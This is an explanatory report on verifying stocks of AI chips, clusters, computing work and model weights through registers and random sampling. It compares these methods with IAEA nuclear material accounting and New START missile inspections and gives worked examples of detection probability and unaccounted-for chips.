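# Full counts and random samples in verifying AI chips, computing clusters and model weights

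## What are the assets, and what does it mean to count or sample them?

Verifying AI computing assets means checking what their holders declare about which advanced processors they own, how the processors are connected, what work they do, and where the resulting models are kept. The verifier may be a regulator, another state or an auditor. It can try to record and inspect every item, as in a census, or inspect a random sample and infer how likely a violation is across the rest. Most published proposals combine the two by having the verifier spot-check a list of declared items.

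### Chips, clusters, work and weights

An AI chip is a processor built for data-center AI work. The H100, from the American company Nvidia, is the usual unit of comparison, and an H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to that of one H100. Chips suit a ledger well because each is a solid object with a serial number and is expensive enough for owners to keep track of. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025.

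A cluster is a set of AI chips networked together so that they can work on one task. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites the repair record of a modest example, a fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Clusters are harder to count than chips, because somebody has to decide where one cluster ends and the next begins. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) explains that a US export rule of November 2026 adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which are separate sites that operate as one pooled resource. An owner can also dissolve a cluster without destroying any chips, by unplugging the cables that connect them.

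Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B model took about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A thousand H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need roughly five months to do that much work. The work leaves no object that an inspector could tag, so a verifier has to estimate how many operations a set of chips performed over some period and compare the total with the jobs that the holder reports.

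Training leaves behind the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The weights of gpt-oss-120B are more than a hundred billion numbers in a set of files that OpenAI put online for anyone to download. Unlike the other assets, weights can be stolen by copying. This matters for any count because they can escape a holder's custody (the responsibility for where an item is, who can reach it and what happens to it) without anything going missing, whereas a stolen chip leaves an empty slot.

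### Why an overseer would want an account of them

Governments already need such an account to enforce export controls. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, but smugglers have still diverted hundreds of thousands of chips, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Diversion here means moving a declared item to an undeclared place, user or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that administers the controls, wants to know whether exported chips are still at the locations listed on their licenses.

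Since November 2026, checking compliance with US export rules has also required knowing who uses the chips. A new rule requires a license for chips destined for a data center anywhere in the world that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other places, remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of capacity in US export law. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A chip that has not moved can therefore need a new authorization when its use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. The same rule eased controls on model weights by removing the export classification that the Biden administration had introduced for them in January 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final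 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The other setting, an international agreement to limit AI development, is still hypothetical. The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 has no verification mechanism, according to *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026). But *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether states sign a binding agreement can depend on whether each could tell if the others were complying. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists unauthorized training runs and unauthorized data centers as two violations that a verifier would have to detect.

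The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute shows how detailed the accounting might have to be. It would prohibit training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a fifth of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. To enforce this limit on chips, an overseer would have to look for half-million-dollar purchases in a market where the largest buyers order hundreds of thousands of chips.

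### What a register can show

A register lists each declared item with its identity, holder and location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which owners and data-center operators must report their chips and the chips' locations to a central regulator, and every sale requires an update. Malaysia is preparing a similar rule that will require data centers to declare imported AI chips, but only chips subject to US export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

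The register's coverage gap consists of the items that exist but are missing from it. A gap can result from concealment or from how the law is written. If someone wanted to know Malaysia's total AI computing capacity, for example, the chips outside US controls would be part of the gap even if every operator had followed the rules.

A full census attempts to list and check every item of a kind. In sampled verification, the verifier checks randomly chosen items and infers from them how likely a violation is across the whole. Sampling reduces the work of checking but not of listing, since the sample must be drawn from a list. The inspections that Avellar and Grunewald propose therefore begin with the company handing over an inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks. Inspectors then read the numbers on a random sample of chips. In another of their schemes, BIS would draw serial numbers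 from a central register and give the owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate.

Suppose a register lists 1,000 chips, of which 50 are missing because their holders secretly sold them. Another 200 chips in the same country were never registered. The verifier draws serial numbers at random from the register and goes to look for those chips.

| Registered chips checked | Chance of finding at least one missing chip | Missing chips found, on average | Unregistered chips found |
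|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 65% | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 96% | 3 | 0 |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 15 | 0 |
| 1,000 (all) | 100% | 50 | 0 |

The uncertainty in the middle columns is sampling error, the chance difference between a sample and the list it is drawn from. If the verifier checks 60 chips, it will usually find between one and six missing, which scales up to an estimate of 17 to 100 missing chips across the whole register. A larger sample narrows this range, and checking all 1,000 chips removes it. The last column stays the same whatever the sample size, because a full check of the register is a full census only if the register is complete. After the full check, the verifier knows that exactly 5 percent of the registered chips are missing, but 200 more chips were never on the register, so it cannot account for 250 of the 1,200 chips in the country, or 21 percent.

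Whether a gap of 200 chips matters depends on the rule. If they are H100s, they could perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about five months, enough to reach the limit proposed by Scher and colleagues. Running a finished model takes relatively few chips, so the tolerable gap there is even smaller. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that a ban on certain uses of existing models would require monitoring nearly all relevant clusters. Rules against very large training runs look easier to verify. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that an evader who spreads training over many small sites loses efficiency and needs more chips in total, and that obtaining so many outside a broad register would require large-scale smuggling or manufacturing.

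Detection probability is the chance that a check finds a violation of a stated size, if one exists. The figure is incomplete without that size, because the sample of 60 has a 96 percent chance of detecting a violation if 50 chips are missing, but only a 27 percent chance if 5 are missing.

These percentages also assume that inspectors can always tell when a chip is missing. US prosecutors alleged in 2026 that men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro had used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. If replicas filled all 50 empty places and inspectors recognized half of those they examined, the chance of catching at least one with a sample of 60 would drop to just under 80 percent. Even checking all 1,000 would turn up only about 25 of the 50.

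Inspectors can find some unregistered chips by taking chips from the racks and checking whether their numbers are in the register. This works only in the halls they enter. To find undeclared buildings, they need other leads, and Wasil and colleagues suggest customs records, electricity use and whistleblowers, among others. Avellar and Grunewald note that heavy reliance on facility-based inspections contributed to the failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

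### Declared and undeclared uses

The same line runs through the most detailed framework in the field. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider rules on large-scale AI, by which they mean the use of thousands of high-end chips over several months. They divide the verifier's task into two goals. Goal 1 is to verify that declared uses of computing comply with the rules, and goal 2 is to verify that there are no undeclared uses. Each goal has two parts:

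- 1.A: the chips really did the training run or other job that the holder reported.
- 1.B: that job, accurately reported, meets the rules, for instance because the model passed a required safety test.
- 2.A: the declared clusters did no further large-scale work that the holder left out.
- 2.B: there are no undeclared clusters, whether inside a known data center or somewhere else.

If all four statements are true, no large-scale violation can have taken place. The framework requires declarations of who owns large clusters and how they use them. Baker and colleagues consider a register of individual chips a helpful but not strictly necessary way to organize the ownership declarations.

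Both groups of chips in the example above matter for 2.B, because the 50 that left their registered places and the 200 that nobody registered could now be part of a hidden cluster. Sampling the register helps with 2.B by making it risky to build such a cluster from registered chips, but it does not stop anyone from using chips that were never registered.

A holder who means to cheat will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, so the detection probability of the whole system is about that of its weakest part. If a regime has a 95 percent chance of catching false reports about declared clusters but a 10 percent chance of finding a hidden one, its detection probability against such a cheat is near 10 percent, and spending more on samples from the register will hardly raise it. But Baker and colleagues note that the route that is easiest to hide may cost too much to be worth taking,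 and that a cheat may combine small violations of several kinds, which changes the odds of detection.

### Who has to explain a discrepancy

Suppose that the inspectors who drew 60 serial numbers cannot find three of the chips. The chips may be in a repair shop. At the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, technicians replaced about 0.45 percent of a fleet of 1,056 chips each year because of faults, a rate that would come to four or five chips a year in a register of 1,000. But the missing chips may also be in another country, and the inspectors cannot tell from an empty slot which explanation is right.

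Accountability begins when a named holder has a duty to explain a discrepancy and faces consequences for failing to. The inspection report that Avellar and Grunewald outline would record any discrepancies, with explanations or proposed corrections, and could inform a decision on renewing the license. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses to findings that remain ambiguous under an international agreement. The verifier could ask for clarification, open a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks, demand a pause in a cluster's operation, or impose partial penalties.

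It is often difficult to identify the right holder. Chips pass from Nvidia through server builders, distributors and resellers, and under US law the earlier sellers are not liable for what happens after a resale unless they had "knowledge" that the buyer meant to divert the goods. The foreign reseller is liable, but tracing chips through its books may be impractical without its government's help. Colocation, in which one company provides the building and another owns or rents the machines inside, makes identification harder still. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times says colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing capacity.

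Lawmakers can settle part of this by deciding in advance who must know. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule presumes that an exporter knew of the prohibited use if a foreign data center cannot or will not supply enough information about its customers. This gives the exporter good reason to ask before it ships. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar approach between states, in which cloud providers and host governments would have a duty to report violations on their machines or territory, and failure to report would be treated as a sign of complicity.

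In the example, the register names the holder of each of the three chips that the sample found missing. The verifier can estimate that dozens more are missing, but it does not know which ones, and it cannot ask a holder to account for a particular chip until it has looked for that chip. The 200 unregistered chips have no declared holder, so an inspector who found one would first have to establish whose it was.

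## How do inspectors keep account of physical stocks?

Nuclear inspectors have been comparing records with physical stocks for about fifty years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs checks, known as safeguards, to verify that states which have renounced nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium from their power stations, fuel factories and laboratories. The agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year in more than 1,300 facilities, according to *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) puts the agency's 2022 verification budget at roughly $150 million.

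### From declaration to closing balance

Inspectors start with the state's own account. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the standard arrangement for countries without nuclear weapons, a government must declare the facilities that hold nuclear material and report how much each one has. Uranium mines and mills are exempt, so even an honest declaration omits the uranium held there.

The IAEA accounts for nuclear material by "material balance area", which its safeguards glossary defines as an area where it is possible to determine how much material enters, leaves and is inside. The operator keeps a ledger for each area, recording receipts, shipments, plutonium formed in a reactor and material lost through radioactive decay. The operator also takes stock periodically, usually once a year, and the state sends the agency an itemized list. According to Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA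 Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, the list gives the type, quantity, form and location of the material and any changes since the last report. Krawec sketches an equivalent for data centers that covers chips, networking hardware and cooling systems, but rates its feasibility as low for now because no central body has the power to demand it.

IAEA inspectors first compare the records with each other. A shipment reported by one site should match a receipt at another, and a reactor's reported plutonium production should fit the heat it generated. The inspectors then check the stock itself by counting containers, reading serial numbers and, as Baker describes, tipping cans to test their weight.

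A count does not show what is inside a container, so inspectors also measure a random sample with scales and radiation detectors and send small amounts to a laboratory. The right instrument depends on how a thief would take the material. If a thief emptied three drums, a cheap detector would reveal the loss at once, but only if the inspector tested one of those three. Skimming 2 percent from every drum would affect any drum the inspector chose, but only a precise measurement would detect it. Inspectors therefore take quick readings of many containers and precise readings of a smaller random sample.

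The glossary gives three common levels for random checks, with target detection probabilities of 20, 50 and 90 percent. Baker reports a target of 90 to 95 percent for the most sensitive material. As with the replica servers, the actual probability is lower if inspectors sometimes fail to recognize a tampered drum.

After measuring a container, inspectors can avoid measuring it again by closing it with a seal, a device that shows whether anyone has opened the container, and pointing a camera at the room. Some seals are loops of wire attached to a numbered body with unique markings. Others have a battery-powered circuit that monitors a fiber-optic loop and logs every opening. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the footage shows nobody moving the container, the inspectors treat the old measurement as still valid. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. It matters most where access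 is difficult. When a reactor runs for 18 months between refuelings, for example, inspectors may complete an annual check without looking at the fuel in the core, because it has been under seal since their last inspection. If a seal is broken, the inspectors have to measure the contents again, though this does not prove theft, since somebody may have cut the seal by accident or in an emergency.

The last step is to close the balance. The operator takes stock once more and calculates the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

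MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

"Receipts" and "shipments" cover all recorded increases and decreases, including production and decay. Suppose a store starts the year with 1,000 sealed cans, receives 50 and ships 30. It should have 1,020 at the end. If the inspectors count 1,020, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is zero. If they count 1,019, somebody has to find the missing can or the mistake in the books.

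### Why a 1 percent error matters

In a reprocessing plant, workers dissolve spent reactor fuel and separate out the plutonium, which for much of its time there is a powder or a liquid in pipes and tanks. The operator can't count it like cans and has to calculate the amount from volumes, weights and concentrations, each measured with some error. For such "bulk" material, the IAEA expects the MUF to differ from zero even if nobody has stolen anything.

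The agency aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Baker notes that critics consider these figures two to eight times too high. The agency also wants to detect the loss in time. It estimates that turning plutonium metal into bomb components would take seven to ten days, while plutonium in spent fuel would take one to three months and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. It bases its inspection intervals, typically one, three or twelve months, on such estimates.

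A hypothetical reprocessing plant has 500 kg of plutonium at the start of the year, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and measures 592 kg at the end. The MUF is 8 kg, which is one significant quantity, but it would not cause alarm because it is well within the measurement uncertainty. The IAEA's standard for plutonium reprocessing is a standard deviation of 1 percent. If that applies to the 8,000 kg passing through the plant, the standard deviation is 80 kg. An honest operator could easily report a loss of 50 kg one year and a gain of 50 kg the next.

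Inspectors treat a MUF as suspicious when it exceeds a set threshold. A low threshold would lead to constant accusations against honest operators, so the agency generally keeps the risk of a false alarm to around 1 percent. For this plant, the threshold would be about 186 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the annual balance would perform as follows.

| Plutonium removed during the year | Significant quantities | Chance of an alarm |
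|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 1.3% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 9% |
| 160 kg | 20 | 37% |
| 290 kg | 36 | 90% |

A thief who took enough plutonium for one bomb would be hardly more likely to set off an alarm than an operator who took nothing. The thief would not have to falsify the books, because the missing plutonium would look like ordinary measurement error. The IAEA calls this "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). In the other main method, "diversion into D", the books still list the stolen material as present, and inspectors can discover the theft only by measuring the containers it came from.

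Closing the balance more often helps somewhat. With monthly balances, and errors that shrink in proportion to the amount processed, the standard deviation would fall to just under 7 kg. A sudden theft of 8 kg would then raise an alarm about 13 percent of the time. But the risk of at least one false alarm over the year would rise to 11 percent, and a patient thief could take two-thirds of a kilogram each month. Adding up the monthly results reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones, such as an instrument that always reads slightly high. This is one reason the IAEA backs up its accounts with cameras, seals and automatic monitors.

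Now suppose the same 8,000 kg is stored in 1,000 sealed cans of 8 kg each. If someone takes a can, the inspectors can discover the loss by counting. The 1 percent error matters only if they have reason to doubt a seal. To go unnoticed, a thief would have to leave a convincing dummy or get into a can without damaging its seal.

### Declaring every missile but visiting only some sites

Missiles, like cans and unlike plutonium solution, can be counted one by one. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 (START I) and its successor, New START, signed in 2010, limited the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two governments had to tell each other where all their treaty-limited missiles and bombers were and send updates when they moved them. Every missile and heavy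 bomber under New START also had a unique identifier that inspectors could check (US State Department, Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, 2010).

Inspectors checked only part of a register that was meant to be complete. START I allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year for about 70 facilities, while New START allowed 18 a year for 35 Russian facilities, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010). Without repeat visits, American inspectors could see at most 40 percent of the sites in a year under START I and just over half under New START. Ten of the 18 New START inspections were for bases with deployed weapons, and each combined two checks that had required separate visits under START I.

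A limited quota could still be effective because the declarations were detailed. Baker points out that if Russia had declared only its total number of missiles, the United States would have needed to know about many of the bases to prove the figure false. Since Russia declared how many missiles it had at each base, a wrong number at a single base would be enough to prove the declaration false. Short notice made it harder to correct the number before the inspectors arrived. New START did not limit missiles in storage, but they also had to carry identifiers. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes this as a way to reduce concern about concealed missiles. An inspector who found a missile whose identifier was not in the database would have good evidence that it was undeclared.

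Even a complete list of missiles could give a misleading total of warheads. START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying the maximum number of warheads attributed to that type. This rule gave the United States a total of more than 5,900 deployed warheads in July 2009, although the Pentagon put the real number below 2,200. New START instead required each side to declare how many warheads each missile carried, and inspectors could count them on the missiles they selected. Soft covers over the warheads kept their design secret.

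The United States and the Soviet Union tried a full count at a few factories. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how thirty American inspectors lived next to a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. New START dropped this arrangement but required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left Votkinsk, so that the United States could watch for it by satellite. Baker cites reports that the monitoring was expensive and not very useful, but the Union of Concerned Scientists says that the Bush administration had agreed to end it and that Russia refused to bring it back.

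None of this happens today. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own.

American officials had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. It is much easier to see a missile silo from space than to count the warheads on the missile inside. Officials still judged that Russia had not gone far above the limits. But the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* notes that the State Department could not confirm compliance with the warhead limit for three years in a row, particularly because inspectors had no access to Russian bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an official assessment that Russia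 "may have exceeded" that limit by a small number during parts of 2024.

The treaty expired on February 5, 2026. By late October nothing had replaced it, according to *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát vũ khí* (2026) in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. In November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026) in the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

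### What inspectors have caught and missed

Baker's review of the record up to early 2023 found no known case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. The record covers about fifty years and dozens of countries with nuclear facilities. Inspections may have deterred diversion, or states interested in a bomb may have had better options. Undetected diversion is also harder to rule out at bulk plants than at stores, because an annual balance can reveal so little there.

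Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria instead built facilities that they did not declare while under comprehensive safeguards, and the IAEA's ordinary checks did not reveal them. Iraq was the most serious case. By the early 1990s, it had come close to making nuclear weapons with the help of secret facilities, even though inspectors were visiting its declared ones.

The safeguards agreements were not designed to find secret plants. According to experts whom Baker cites, the negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to discover and report them. Inspections of declared material did sometimes lead to evidence of hidden activity. When inspectors first checked North Korea's declaration, for instance, they found that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The discovery did not stop North Korea from later leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and building nuclear weapons.

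After Iraq, governments gave the IAEA more powers through the Additional Protocol, an optional supplement to safeguards agreements. Its model text dates from 1997. States that accept it must also declare uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors may visit these places at 24 hours' notice and, with some restrictions, take samples anywhere else in the country. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, which laboratories check for particles of uranium or plutonium. In Iran, inspectors found processed uranium this way at three undeclared sites, and the government struggled to explain it.

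Inspectors still need to know where to take wipe samples. Baker concludes that they depend mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies and have no comparably thorough process of their own for finding secret facilities. The protocol is also nearly untested, because Iran is the only country known to have pursued a weapons program while applying it. Confirming that a state has no undeclared material or activity can also take a long time. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating this for 60 of the 132 states that had both agreements in force.

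The agency limits its conclusions to what it could check. It can declare that all of a country's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the country has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's 2024 conclusion for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, covered only material in "selected facilities".

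An account can go out of date quickly, as later happened in Iran. Iran had already stopped applying the Additional Protocol when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. It then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and later that year the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the country's enriched uranium. The agency estimated that when the bombing began, the stockpile included about 440 kg enriched to 60 percent, which contains more than ten significant quantities of uranium-235. In the months that followed, it could not check where the material was.

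### What makes a stock countable

These methods work because of four properties of the things being counted. First, a can of plutonium or a missile is in only one place at a time. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes borrowing material from another site to fill a gap during an inspection. Inspectors can defeat this by visiting both sites at once, because the borrowed can will be missing from one of them.

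An item also persists between visits. If inspectors seal a can in March and find the seal intact in September, they have evidence that the contents are the same, apart from predictable radioactive decay. The can's serial number or markings tell them it is the one they measured last time. Liters of plutonium solution can't be told apart in this way, so the operator has to measure the total and accept the measurement errors.

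Finally, taking an item leaves a shortfall. The MUF formula depends on this, since it compares what should be there with what is there.

AI chips have all four properties, as long as inspectors can distinguish a genuine chip from a replica. Computing work happens on particular chips, but it does not persist and its operations are interchangeable, so inspectors can only estimate a shortfall, with errors like those at a plant that handles material in bulk. Model weights persist, and a verifier with access to the files can tell one model's weights from another's. However, weights can be in many places at once, and copying them leaves no shortfall.

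## Can every AI chip and cluster be counted?

An overseer could count AI chips one by one, as arms inspectors once counted missiles, but there are far more chips. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. By late 2025 the five largest designers of AI chips had shipped roughly 20 million, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's estimates are the closest thing to a public census of AI hardware.

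### Twenty million chips

Chip companies rarely publish exactly how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* mostly estimates the numbers from financial figures. For Nvidia, it divides the revenue in the company's earnings reports among chip models, then uses estimated prices to calculate how many of each were sold. Most of its estimates have a range whose upper end is about twice the lower end.

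According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published in January 2026, the chips sold so far had a combined capacity of more than 15 million H100-equivalents. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* put Google's share at about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's capacity, which implies a total of about 20 million at the end of 2025. The second total is higher partly because the January data on Nvidia ended in October.

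The table adds up the quarterly sales of four kinds of chip in Epoch AI's January data. Epoch converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of an H100. The number of chips and the number of H100-equivalents are both about 20 million by coincidence.

| Chip | Units sold (millions) | Capacity (millions of H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per chip |
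|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU v5e | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 1 |
| Nvidia B300 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

Inspectors look for chips, but most proposed rules limit computing capacity, so a register has to record the model of each chip. If the register missed 200,000 chips, or 1 percent of the total, the missing capacity would depend on which models they were. It would be about 30,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H20s, a weak model that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, and about 500,000 if they were all B300s.

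Epoch AI's corrections to its own data show how far an outside count can go wrong. In January 2026, it revised its assumptions about when Google had moved to newer generations of TPU. This raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5 percent, but its estimate of their capacity by 36 percent. Epoch had also inferred from one large Amazon project that about 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips existed, and said in its January data that it was "relatively confident" the number exceeded 2 million. In March, it cut the estimate to 1.4 million after taking account of sales volumes that Amazon had disclosed. An overseer that could legally require every chip designer to disclose its sales volumes would start with a much better count than Epoch's.

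The count would also have to be continuous. Epoch AI reports that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025 and estimates that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend held through 2026, the total would reach around 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a government had started a one-year census in January 2026, more than half of the capacity in existence at the end would have been added after the census began.

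### Who owns them

Concentrated ownership makes counting chips easier. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. An overseer with accurate inventories from these five companies would have accounted for about 14 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents.

Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips. The remainder is a little under a quarter of the total, or nearly 5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch can assign some of it to particular owners, such as SpaceX. It puts the rest, mostly Nvidia chips, in a category called "Other", for which it has no full breakdown.

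Nobody has counted the chips in "Other", which Epoch AI calculates by subtracting its estimates of known buyers' purchases from total sales. An error in any of those estimates therefore changes the size of "Other" too. For 2025, Epoch attributes about 21 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue to Microsoft, but a rough calculation from Microsoft's capital spending suggests 18 percent. If the lower figure is right, chips worth 3 percent of that revenue belong to someone else. The category resembles "material unaccounted for" in nuclear accounting, except that most of these chips presumably have lawful owners whom Epoch can't identify. A mandatory register would add the most information about this category, because the five largest owners already have good records.

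The owner of a chip is often not its user. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of them rented. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists rented chips under the cloud company that provides them and notes that outside investors own a share of the hardware in some data centers. A register therefore needs separate entries for the owner, the operator of the building and the main user.

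Estimates of China's share of the world total depend heavily on what is counted. Chinese companies lawfully own about 5 percent. Customs records and data on domestic production suggest that about 10 percent of the capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the share at about an eighth by including smuggled chips and foreign chips that Chinese users rent over the internet. These estimates also differ in date and method, but they would disagree even with perfect data because they measure different things.

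### Building a register

The simplest place to start a register is the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designs them. It also joins the processor to its high-bandwidth memory to form the finished package. At that point, the overseer could require a record of the chip's serial number, model, date of manufacture and first buyer.

The holder would then have to report whatever happens to the chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* traces this idea to a 2023 proposal by Fist and Grunewald for enforcing export controls, which would make owners report possession, transfer and decommissioning. In practice, a law would probably need at least these duties:

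- When a chip changes hands, the seller and the buyer both report it, so that the overseer can match the two records.
- When a chip moves to another building, its holder reports the new address.
- When a chip goes missing, its holder reports the serial number by a fixed deadline.
- When a chip fails or its holder scraps it, the holder returns it to the maker or proves that it no longer works.

With these reports, the overseer can close a balance like the one for nuclear material:

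chips unaccounted for = chips made − chips that holders declare − chips destroyed

Suppose a designer's suppliers make 1,000,000 chips. A year later, holders declare 985,000 and prove they have destroyed another 5,000. The remaining 10,000 are unaccounted for. In a plutonium plant, a 1 percent discrepancy could easily be measurement error, but here it means somebody has lost, hidden or failed to report particular chips. The overseer has each missing chip's serial number and the name of its last registered buyer.

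That buyer may be several steps away from the final user, since Nvidia can book a sale when the hardware reaches the company that assembles the server. Weeks or months may pass before the chip is running in a data center. If the register let chips stay "in transit" indefinitely, a reseller could divert them and claim they were delayed.

Keeping records on 20 million AI chips is manageable. Epoch compares the price of an AI chip to that of a new car, and governments already register cars in much larger numbers. Inspecting every chip in person would be far more work. An inspector reading 200 serial numbers a day would need 100,000 working days to check all 20 million, so in practice inspectors would check a sample.

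### What the register would miss

A new register could not track older chips from the factory onward. TSMC and the chip designers could hand over their past sales records, but these would show only the first buyers, and the chips may have been resold several times since. The overseer would have to rely on the current owners to report their chips.

Old chips lose importance as long as the industry keeps growing. Epoch found that developers stopped training frontier models on a leading chip a median of 3.9 years after its release. If the world stock reached 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, chips sold before 2026 would make up only 40 percent of it. But an agreement that stopped the growth would also stop that share from shrinking, and the old chips would remain a large part of the world's supply for years. They would also remain useful to an evader, who can now combine chips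 of different types and ages in a single training run.

Another gap exists because more than one state makes AI chips. US export controls cut the Chinese company Huawei off from TSMC, so it built a separate supply chain, which accounted for about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. Epoch has no revenue figures for Huawei's chips and calls its own ranges for them "relatively unprincipled". An American regulator could get production records from Nvidia, and perhaps from TSMC with Taiwan's help, but it would need Beijing's consent to get them from Huawei. If a register covered both supply chains, each government would have to trust the other's factory records or find a way to test them.

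One such test compares the number of chips that factories report making with the amount of memory that suppliers report delivering. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory. If they reported delivering enough for 1.1 million chips and the factories reported making only 1 million, someone would have to account for the memory for the other 100,000. The test would be less useful if China learned to make enough memory of its own.

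Broken chips create a smaller but permanent gap in the count. If every fleet had the 0.45 percent yearly replacement rate of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, technicians would replace 90,000 chips a year in a world stock of 20 million. Heavier use may cause more failures. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, a yearly rate of about one failure for every six chips, although not every failure requires a new chip. A holder who wanted to divert a few hundred chips from a large fleet could report them as broken without the number looking unusual. The duty to return failed chips is meant to prevent this, but it works only if somebody examines what comes back.

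Finally, the overseer has to decide which chips to register. Leaving out slow ones saves a lot of paperwork. The H20 and the TPU v5e together make up almost a fifth of the world's AI chips but only 3 or 4 percent of its computing capacity, measured in H100-equivalents. That measure reflects only the speed of arithmetic, but running AI models also depends on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A cutoff based on arithmetic speed could exempt chips that are slow at training but good at running finished models.

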